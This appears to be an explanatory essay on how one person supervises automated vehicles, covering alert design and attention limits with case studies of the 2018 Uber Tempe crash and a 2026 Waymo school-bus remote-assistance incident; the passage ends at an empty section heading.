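# Managing a supervisor's attention across a team of unmanned vehicles

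## How one person supervises several vehicles, and what the vehicles leave out

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, watches it and steps in from time to time, while a computer reads the sensors, moves the controls and corrects its own course. Engineers developed the idea for process plants, aircraft and remote-controlled robots. It now also describes driverless cars, delivery drones and military vehicles, and the organisations that run these increasingly assign several vehicles to one supervisor. The supervisor doesn't drive or fly any of them for most of the working day, and knows each vehicle's surroundings mainly from what it sends back. Each vehicle sends what its own task calls for, which may not include the information that should have drawn the supervisor's attention.

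Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's job into five roles, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) list in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. The supervisor plans, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome to plan better next time. Draper and van Breda, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report, add a burden that comes with more capable vehicles. When a vehicle can depart from its plan without approval, the supervisor has to know that it has done so and judge quickly whether the departure was sensible.

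### Four drones and a missing boat

Suppose a motor boat is overdue off a wooded coast with small islands. A supervisor ashore has four search drones and gives each a block of water to cover in parallel strips. Every drone carries a camera and a detector, a program that scores parts of the image by how much they look like a boat. The supervisor's screen shows a map with four tracks, the battery levels, a list of messages and one video window that can display any of the four cameras. Twenty minutes in, drone 3 flies past a column of smoke rising from an island. The supervisor would want to see the smoke whether it came from a signal fire lit by the crew, from the boat itself, or from an unrelated campsite fire that needs putting out.

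The four drones turn, climb and start new strips without the supervisor's approval. Under this arrangement, called management by exception, the supervisor intervenes only when something is flagged or noticed. Under the alternative, management by consent, the automation must get explicit approval before each action. In a 1998 survey of airline pilots cited by Chen and colleagues, most preferred consent in normal circumstances because it left them more control. They preferred exception when they were short of time or heavily loaded, and for tasks that were very complex or not very critical. A supervisor of four drones is often short of time, which is a large part of the case for management by exception.

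How much the supervisor hears under this arrangement varies widely. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published a ten-level scale of automation that distinguishes the possibilities. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts first and then informs the person as necessary. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if its own rules call for a report, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Chen and colleagues place management by exception at about level 6. A drone that steers round an obstacle and records the detour only in a log is at level 8, because the supervisor has to open the log to learn of it.

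### Situation awareness

To intervene well, a supervisor needs what is usually called situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, by the engineer Mica Endsley (1995), gives the standard account, which has three levels. The first is perceiving what is in the environment, such as a grey smudge over the island in drone 3's picture. The second is understanding what that means. The smudge is smoke, the island lies downwind of the boat's last known position, and people who have lost their radio sometimes light fires. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as the wind pushing the smoke across drone 4's block within ten minutes and spoiling its pictures. The higher levels depend on the lower ones, so a supervisor who never notices the smudge can't interpret it. But noticing it doesn't guarantee understanding it, since the supervisor may mistake it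 for mist.

People seldom notice that they are losing situation awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes how a pilot's mental model starts to diverge from reality when the pilot misses some event. The pilot keeps fitting new information into the faulty model until something doesn't fit, and then has to rebuild the whole picture in a hurry. The same could happen to the search supervisor. After recording the island as empty, the supervisor might see drone 3 reach the end of its strip late and blame a headwind.

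Critics have complained that "lost situation awareness" explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that somebody responded badly. Researchers usually respond by measuring awareness separately from performance. They freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask the participant where things are and what they are doing, and score the answers against the true state. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this may partly test memory, and nobody can freeze a real flight. Asking people afterwards to rate their own awareness is easier but has a worse flaw, because people who missed something usually do not know they missed it.

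### Four ways the smoke fails to reach the supervisor

There are four ways Drone 3 could pass the smoke without the supervisor finding out, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The drone may never sense the smoke, because its camera points steeply down at the water and the plume stands above the treeline, outside the frame. Software changes can't recover what the camera never captured. Capturing the smoke would take a wider lens, a second camera or a different flight path.

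A drone searching for a boat may sense smoke and discard it as irrelevant to its task. The plume fills a corner of the frame, the detector compares that corner with the shapes of hulls, and the score comes out close to zero. The drone keeps only frames with high scores, so it drops this one. At the end of the strip it reports, truthfully, that the strip is complete and contains no boat. This is filtering, in which a vehicle leaves out of its reports information that its own task does not use. It can happen without any malfunction. Chen and colleagues describe a related class of failure, called contextual errors, in which a robot performs correctly but inappropriately for the circumstances. The robot cannot recognise such an error, so the operator has to notice it, in this case from a message that gives no sign of a problem.

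In another version the drone recognises the smoke and handles it without reporting it. Besides the boat detector it carries collision-avoidance software, which may well have a category for smoke because smoke blinds cameras. The software plots a detour round the plume and brings the drone back to its strip, and the supervisor's map shows only a kink in the track. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) saw this sort of silence as a general fault of automation. He argued that automation had become powerful enough to take over control from people, but could not handle every abnormality and lacked the continual feedback that human operators routinely give one another. A human co-pilot who steered round a column of smoke would mention it. *The "problem" of automation* (1990), the version published a year later, recommends designing automation to provide such feedback all the time. On that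 view, the drone should have reported the reason for its detour.

Finally, the drone's report may leave out context the supervisor needs to understand the situation. The drone sends "visibility reduced, strip 7", and the supervisor, having read a forecast of sea mist, assumes that is the cause. Or the detector gives a middling score to a dark shape on the beach, and the drone sends a still picture cropped tightly around it. The supervisor sees a rock, rejects it and moves on. The uncropped frame would have shown the fire ten metres away. In both cases the supervisor read the report, so counting messages sent and acknowledged would not reveal the problem.

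These cases can look identical to the supervisor, but they differ in the drone's records. If the raw video contains no smoke, the drone never sensed it. If the video shows smoke but no program acted on it, the drone discarded it. If the records list the smoke as an obstacle, with a manoeuvre beside it but no outgoing message, the drone handled the smoke without reporting it. If the drone sent a message that mentioned only visibility or showed only the rock, the fault lies in the form of the report. Discarding and handling are not always distinct in practice, since one program on board may use what another discards.

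### Why designers filter on purpose

Two limits make it hard for the vehicles to send everything. The first is the radio link. Compressed high-definition video takes several megabits per second, while a position and a battery level fit into about a hundred bytes. A drone flying low behind an island may also have a poor connection just when its pictures matter. A faster link eases this problem.

An hour of searching with four drones yields four hours of video for one person to watch. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on what people can take in and interpret. A supervisor who receives four unfiltered streams has to ignore three of them, and so has a fair chance of missing smoke that one of the drones films. Filtering the video on board the vehicles allows fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise at once, to rise above one or two. It also shortens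 the time a vehicle in difficulty waits for the supervisor's attention.

*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) draws on interviews with 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles about the US military's plan to replace crews of two or three people per mission with a single supervisor for several vehicles and missions. Cook and Smallman expected the vehicles to improve vastly, but they expected future supervisors to have the same narrow attention and limited memory as the operators of 2013. The vehicles have improved a great deal since then, so the old findings about attention are now more useful than the old findings about vehicles. Designers still have to decide what information to filter out and when to interrupt the supervisor.

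### Alerts, and what they cannot flag

Designers usually use alerts to tell the supervisor what the vehicles would otherwise leave unreported. An event-based alert is a signal sent when a particular thing happens. For example, the screen flashes when drone 3 stops moving, or a tone sounds when the detector on drone 1 marks a possible boat. The designer must name each event in advance and supply a way to recognise it.

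A condition-based alert goes out when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The designer chooses both the quantity and the limit. The quantity can be a plain reading or a trend, such as how fast the contrast of drone 3's picture has fallen over the last minute. It can also describe the supervisor's behavior. For example, an alert might go out when nobody has opened drone 3's video for ten minutes. The hard part is choosing the limit, because one that is too easy to reach causes false alarms, where there is no real problem, and one that is too hard to reach causes misses, where a real problem triggers no alert.

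Some alerts are borderline cases. If an alert goes out when a drone has been stationary for thirty seconds, the supervisor sees it as reporting an event, that the drone has stopped. By the definitions it is condition-based, because the software measures a duration and compares it with a limit, and a drone that pauses for twenty seconds triggers no alert. Since crossing a limit is also an event, the distinction depends on whether the designer had to specify a kind of event or a quantity with a threshold.

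An event-based alert for smoke works only if somebody anticipated smoke. A condition-based alert can instead respond to falling contrast, whether the cause is smoke, fog or a dirty lens, but the supervisor then has to find out which it is. This covers more problems but also produces more unimportant alerts.

Someone must also decide which of the alerts reach the screen. Cook and Smallman laid out a graded scheme for this, using readings of a vehicle's health such as engine temperature and oil level:

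- The person watches the readings and is responsible for finding every value out of range.
- The automation alerts the person to all values out of range, and the person decides which deserve attention.
- The automation alerts the person to a selection, which the person reviews and then approves or dismisses, much as in management by consent.
- The automation decides which values are of concern, and the person has a limited time to dismiss the alerts, much as in management by exception.
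- The automation decides, and the person can neither review nor dismiss.

Each step down the list spares the supervisor some work and adds a further layer of filtering, this time applied to the alerts themselves.

An alert built on the vehicle's own perception cannot flag what that perception dropped. If drone 3's alerts use the output of its boat detector, and the detector has discarded the smoke, no alert setting, however sensitive, will report it. The difficulty varies across the four omissions. If the drone handled the smoke silently, the information is on board and a new reporting rule would release it. If the drone reported too narrowly, a wider crop or a fuller message might be enough. If the detector discarded the smoke, an alert that takes its input upstream of the detector, as the contrast alert does, can still report it. If the drone never sensed the smoke, no alert that depends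 on sensing it will work. The ten-minute reminder to look at drone 3 runs on a clock and needs no perception, but it sends the supervisor to a camera that may be pointing the wrong way.

Designers can add a second detector for smoke and fire, which would work in this instance. But it would add only one entry to the automation scope, the set of events that the automation is built to detect and handle. In *Guided Attention For Autonomous System Supervision*, Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2012) expected future supervisors to manage "deterministic and brittle" automation in unpredictable, changing surroundings. No list of detectors can be complete under those conditions. Cook and Smallman also note that using automation to monitor other automation gives the supervisor one more system to monitor.

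### When the information is on the screen

The supervisor may not notice the smoke even when it is on the display. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in what one is looking at, even a large one. A change normally catches the eye because it involves movement or a flicker. If it happens while the person is looking elsewhere, or at the same instant as another flash on the screen, the person misses that cue and can find the change only by comparing the present picture with the remembered one, which people do badly. While our supervisor spends half a minute on drone 1's possible boat, drone 3's track develops its kink. When the supervisor looks back, the map still shows four tracks and nothing looks new. Supervising several vehicles requires constantly switching between them, which creates the conditions for change blindness. Eye-movement records can't settle whether someone noticed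 a change, because people can look at an item without perceiving it accurately. Nguyen and colleagues mention this as the "look but do not see" phenomenon.

Change blindness can affect a supervisor who is busy and alert, whereas loss of vigilance comes during quiet hours. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period, and it tends to decline with time. The psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues argued that it declines because such watching, although it looks dull, is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, considered the decline a possible operational problem for surveillance with several drones. He suggested that Warm's theory may need amending for supervisors who juggle several light tasks, because they also change how they work as they tire. More automation can make the problem worse.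 Chen and colleagues observe that at the top of the ten-level scale, where the computer makes every decision, monitoring becomes a pure vigilance task and encourages complacency. Norman, repeating an earlier argument in an essay on automated cars, held that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because people who watch it work for hundreds or thousands of hours come to expect that it always will. A supervisor whose drones have correctly reported every empty strip all season has good reason to believe drone 3 when it reports another.

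## The 2018 Uber test car that detected a pedestrian and did not warn its operator in time

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved a single self-driving test car with an operator in the driver's seat, not a person supervising several vehicles. This section covers it because investigators published, second by second, what the car's software had detected and what signals it gave the operator. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

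At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. A Volvo XC90 running driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The operator's job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency.

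### How the software failed to predict her path

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still project their path from their speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

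| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Car travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
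| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; software holds back braking |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | First alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

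For four seconds the sensors recorded something moving sideways across the road, but the software never combined those positions into a path. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted movement along the left lane, where vehicles and bicycles usually go. Because that lane was next to the car's own, the software saw nothing to avoid and did not alert the operator. This is filtering, as when the search drone's boat detector discarded the smoke. The software did treat Herzberg as an obstacle 1.5 seconds before impact, but it planned a way around her without telling the operator.

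### The one-second delay

The software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for deceleration to increase faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay ATG called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

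If the hazard remained afterwards, the software braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful, and the operator had already looked up by then. In May, Fortune (2018) quoted a statement in the NTSB's preliminary report that the system "is not designed to alert the operator", but the final report shows that an alert existed.

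Removing the delay would not have saved Herzberg. ATG limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Even if it had started braking at once within its limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. An alert at that moment would have left the operator just over a second to react, so a usable warning had to come earlier, while the system was still changing its classification of her.

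### Why Uber designed it this way

ATG told investigators that it held back braking because it feared the software, which was still in development, would detect hazards that did not exist and make violent manoeuvres in traffic. The worry was reasonable, given that in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking led to any of these collisions.

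The operator was supposed to make up for the delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, ATG expected the operator to intervene if a collision was truly imminent, but not if the software had made an error. So the operator had to tell real emergencies from false ones without being alerted when the software detected either.

ATG had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as ATG's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, assuming perfect sensors and testing 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did not respond, the car missed her in 17 variations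 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried a second person to record unusual events. After a tablet made recording simpler, ATG dropped this role, which let it run more cars. The NTSB doesn't explain why ATG chose to discard tracking history. It notes that ATG trained operators to expect jaywalkers, although its software had no provision for them.

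Each of these choices left more for the lone operator to catch. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the prediction rules did not place Herzberg in the car's expected path. The false-alarm rule then delayed the warning for another second. ATG had also removed both the Volvo warning and the colleague who might have spoken up.

### The operator and the company

The operator was watching her phone. Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 until 9:59 p.m. She had put the phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction before the crash.

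The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the lax monitoring that reliable automation encourages. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Drivers commonly look away when a car drives itself. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which drivers looked at the road 75.4 per cent of the time in manual driving and 41.2 per cent in automated driving. But those drivers had other tasks to do, while ATG's operator had been instructed to watch.

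ATG could have checked whether its operators were watching the road, because its cars had cameras facing them. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. In checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. After the crash, it went back to putting two operators in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The operator had looked away for at least three seconds seven times in the three minutes before the crash, so such a system might well have sounded before Herzberg came into view.

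### Two readings of the crash

The crash can be blamed on the operator, who was watching television instead of the road, or on Uber, which relied on her to handle emergencies but built a car that did not alert her to them. The Board accepted parts of both explanations but named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

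Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that "automation complacency" is a folk-psychology label that attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, cite an earlier analysis that criticized relying too heavily on the safety driver to watch for hazards over long periods. They also note that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

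The record gives the first reading some support. Nothing blocked the operator's view, and a police officer driving the same car at night could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. Green's explanation fits the job in general better than it fits that evening. The operator began streaming before the car reached a public road, so a long watch had not worn her down, although dozens of uneventful trips may have persuaded her that it was safe.

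The evidence for the second reading is equally firm. The operator received no signal for 5.4 seconds after the first detection, and the warning then came too late to help even someone watching the road. ATG's own checks had caught 18 operators using their phones, so it should not have made an operator's unaided attention its main defence in an emergency. She did not brake because she was inattentive, and the system was not designed to regain her attention in time.

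### Would an alert for unstable classification have helped?

One measurement suggests how quickly the operator might have responded if ATG had added a condition-based alert that sounded whenever a tracked object kept changing class. Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alert sounded to signal that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had begun full braking about two seconds before impact. That figure is cautious because it seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time available, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. From 44 mph, at the 0.92 g deceleration that police measured for this car and road, the car would need about 21 metres to stop, so full braking from roughly 1.2 seconds before impact might just have been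 enough.

An alert at the first change of class, 5.2 seconds before impact, would therefore have let the operator brake in time even if she took three seconds to respond. With the same response time, an alert at the second change, 4.2 seconds before impact, would have led her to brake at about the last possible moment. If the limit were three changes, the alert could have come 3.8 seconds before impact at the earliest, and the car would have hit Herzberg at around 20 mph. These estimates may overstate the alert's benefit, because the operator would have had to look up, find the object and judge what it was doing, whereas a disengagement alert has one meaning and calls for one action.

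The alert would also have needed its own tracking. When lidar picked Herzberg up at 5.2 seconds, ATG's software treated her as a new object, so there was no existing track on which to count a change. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that deals with this by removing the class labels, matching objects between video frames by position, then restoring the labels and checking whether they agree. It ran at around 20 frames a second, fast enough for this purpose.

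The rate of needless alerts is much less certain, because the NTSB did not publish how often ATG's software changed its classifications on ordinary trips. ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. One needless alert per loop would have meant one roughly every 20 minutes for each operator, which might be bearable. But a street contains many objects, and distant ones probably change class often as the car approaches. Chen and colleagues found that objects close together can cause false alarms, because the monitor matches one object with its neighbour. They reduced these false alarms by letting an object match several candidates.

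Published accuracy figures can make such monitors seem more selective than an operator would find them. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short checks for suspicious outputs, such as an object that rapidly changes class or flickers in and out of a video. Between 88 and 100 per cent of the alarms from the checks tested pointed to real errors by the software. But some real errors, such as one about a parked van, don't justify interrupting an operator. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), checks on whether objects' positions were plausible had a false-alarm rate below 5 per thousand under simulated noise. At 5 per thousand, a car running 20 checks a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

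*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many inconsistencies matter for safety. It compares the reasoning that driving models state with the paths they choose. Human reviewers judged 26 cases inconsistent, and only 7 of those involved an unsafe path. The sample is small and the kind of inconsistency is different, but if unstable classifications behaved similarly, nearly three-quarters of the alerts they triggered would be needless, and operators would have good reason to start ignoring them.

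The alert would also miss some dangers. It would not have sounded if the software had steadily classified Herzberg as a vehicle. Instability can also start too late for the alert to help. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just struck. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the Cruise car tracked the pedestrian for 38 seconds, but the tracking became intermittent only in the last two.

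A better alert would sound only when an object with an unstable classification was moving towards the car's lane. To detect that movement, the software would have to keep the object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It could then use those positions to predict the collision and brake without waiting for the operator. After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep these positions and predict jaywalking, removed the one-second delay, and kept Volvo's systems on. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

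ATG also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and in Tempe it had allowed 45 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph, so its software has more time to check a doubtful detection before braking. The Pittsburgh result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily on N. Mill Avenue.

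## The Waymo car that asked a remote assistant about a school bus in January 2026

In January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about it to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The car then illegally passed the bus. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg without alerting the operator. The best account of the Austin incident is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on 3 March 2026.

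### What happened on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop too. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, was heading east in the left through-lane. The NTSB gives this order of events:

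1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

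Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. The NTSB doesn't say how many seconds separated these steps. Shepardson (2026), in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles led the car to send the prompt. That is plausible, but the NTSB doesn't say what led to the prompt and has not yet determined a probable cause.

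### How request-driven remote assistance works

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle, in response to some event, so that it can continue its trip. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions with several rival ones in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. They say remote monitoring, which means watching the data a vehicle sends back, may precede or accompany either activity.

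Companies differ in how much they monitor their vehicles. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them about their remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists respond to triggers sent by a truck. If nobody responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, said its staff monitor the fleet but help only when a car requests it. Waymo said its agents do not monitor cars continuously and only respond to requests.

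In its letter to Markey, Waymo explained that the car starts every exchange. The driving software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of task. The car keeps driving or waiting in the meantime, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The software can use or reject any answer it receives. The agent then returns to a pool and may next handle a request from a car in another city.

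According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can read the car's question, watch and rewind live video from its exterior cameras, and view a 3D drawing of what the car perceives. Their answers can change the car's behavior to different degrees. An agent might confirm which lane a row of traffic cones closes, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around an obstacle. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, an agent in Novi phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

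Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies.

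### How many cars there are for each assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio isn't fan-out in the usual sense, because nobody oversees those 43 cars, which are far more than anyone could watch. An agent's workload depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes. Waymo withheld the frequency as confidential, along with its ratios of agents to vehicles. Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants intervene.

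Waymo was providing 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for every hour that an agent was on duty. If every trip had produced one request that needed an answer, each agent would have had a little under two minutes per request, before allowing for breaks or for several requests arriving together. The actual number of requests per trip could be much lower, or higher on difficult streets.

Waymo told Markey that the average time between a request and the answer is "a matter of seconds". Little of that is transmission delay, which has a one-way median of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. Most of the rest must be the time an agent takes to look, decide and respond. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, so they have an incentive to answer quickly as well as correctly.

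### The right moment and a narrow question

The request in Austin successfully directed the assistant's attention. It alerted the assistant to one car in a fleet of thousands while that car was stationary and a person could still help. Nobody had to watch hours of uneventful driving to catch the moment, as Uber's operator was supposed to. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the incident would be a good example of request-driven assistance working.

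But the assistant also learned from the prompt what to look for. The decision on East Oltorf Street was whether the car should stay where it was, but the assistant received a question about whether the other vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't make out any signals, and the car's software received the same answer in each case.

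The quoted prompt also leaves out what the car would do with the answer. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was picking up children, when a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. An assistant who knows that "No" will release the car has good reason to check again before choosing it. The NTSB has not published the rest of the screen, so the assistant may have had this information in another form, and may also have been able to answer "not sure".

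This resembles the search drone that sent a tightly cropped picture of a rock when there was a fire ten metres away. In both cases, the person read the vehicle's report, but it directed their attention to only part of the situation. The difference is that the Waymo assistant probably had the wider view available. Live video from several cameras doesn't help much, though, if a person looks at it only long enough to answer the vehicle's question.

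Waymo guards against bad advice by letting the car refuse it. In a video accompanying Waymo's 2024 description, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Software can make that check well because it compares the proposed path with objects it has detected. It is less able to check an answer about what an object is, because the car sends that kind of question when its own perception is uncertain. Markey's office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a Waymo car can act on a wrong answer about a road sign or signal, but it is little evidence of whether the car would accept a path that led into a pedestrian.

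The car was also obeying the law before it received any help. Waymo describes requests made when the software could have proceeded on its own as "a helpful safety redundancy". A second opinion adds safety if it can only make the car more cautious, but here one person's mistake was enough to make it less cautious.

### Why the assistant may have answered "No"

The NTSB has established what question the car sent, how the assistant replied and what the bus was displaying. It has published nothing about what the assistant looked at, for how long, or what they thought they saw. Any explanation of the error is therefore an inference, though some fit the known facts better than others.

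Something may have blocked the view of the bus, but the order of events gives this little support. The bus faced the car from across a turning lane and a westbound lane. Three vehicles drove through that gap, but the NTSB lists them before the prompt, and the vehicle that passed between the prompt and the answer was on the car's other side. Poor video could have had a similar effect. Flashing lights can also look dark for an instant, although an extended stop arm would stay visible between flashes.

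The assistant may not have known what had happened earlier in the scene. A driver in the car would have watched the bus pull up, its lights start to flash and its arms swing out, but the assistant joined after all that. Rewinding the video would have shown some of it, though the assistant would have taken longer to handle the request. The NTSB doesn't say whether this assistant did so.

The other drivers may also have misled the assistant. A vehicle drove past the bus while the assistant was considering the question, and anyone who rewound the video might have seen three more do the same. People often work out the rules at an unfamiliar place by watching other drivers, which on this street would have suggested that the bus was not loading.

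Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information, and whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Delay is unlikely to explain the wrong answer, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the prompt and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. A picture half a second old should have shown the same thing as a current one. The licence question mainly concerns Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who hold local licences, and this assistant was in Michigan. The assistant may also have seen the signals clearly and selected the wrong answer by mistake.

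### A prompt that shows the evidence

A yes/no prompt takes a second or two to read, the software can use the answer without interpreting it, and Waymo can score the answer afterwards. These advantages help a service with about 70 people on duty.

Suppose the prompt had instead listed the evidence on each side: the car had stopped for a probable school bus and had detected flashing red lights and something shaped like a stop arm, but three vehicles had driven past. Suppose it had also stated that the car would proceed if the assistant judged that the bus wasn't loading. To release the car, the assistant would then have had to reject two specific pieces of evidence, knowing the consequence. The NTSB hasn't published what the car's software detected, so the car may not have had this evidence.

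The main weakness of an evidence list is that it comes from the same perception that produced the doubt. If the software had missed the stop arm, the list would have omitted it, and the assistant might have concluded from the omission that there was no arm. A list can also make poor evidence look strong. Three passing vehicles would look like strong evidence that the bus wasn't loading, but in this case the drivers were breaking the law. And a longer prompt takes longer to read, which matters if requests are waiting.

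Changing the prompt could provide some of the benefit with fewer resources. The prompt could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, next to an enlarged picture of the bus and a wide view of the street. It could offer "can't tell" as an answer, which would keep the car where it is. It could also show what the car will do next. Zoox told Markey that its staff can already see this.

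Another remedy would change how the car uses the answer. It could accept one person's "Yes" but wait for a second person to confirm a "No" whenever it detected any sign of a stop arm. This would occasionally hold up traffic behind a bus that was only parked, but it would also catch accidental wrong answers, which rewording the question can't prevent. Experiments could measure how many errors each of these changes would remove, ideally using recorded scenes in which other drivers behave badly.

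### The recall and the incidents that followed

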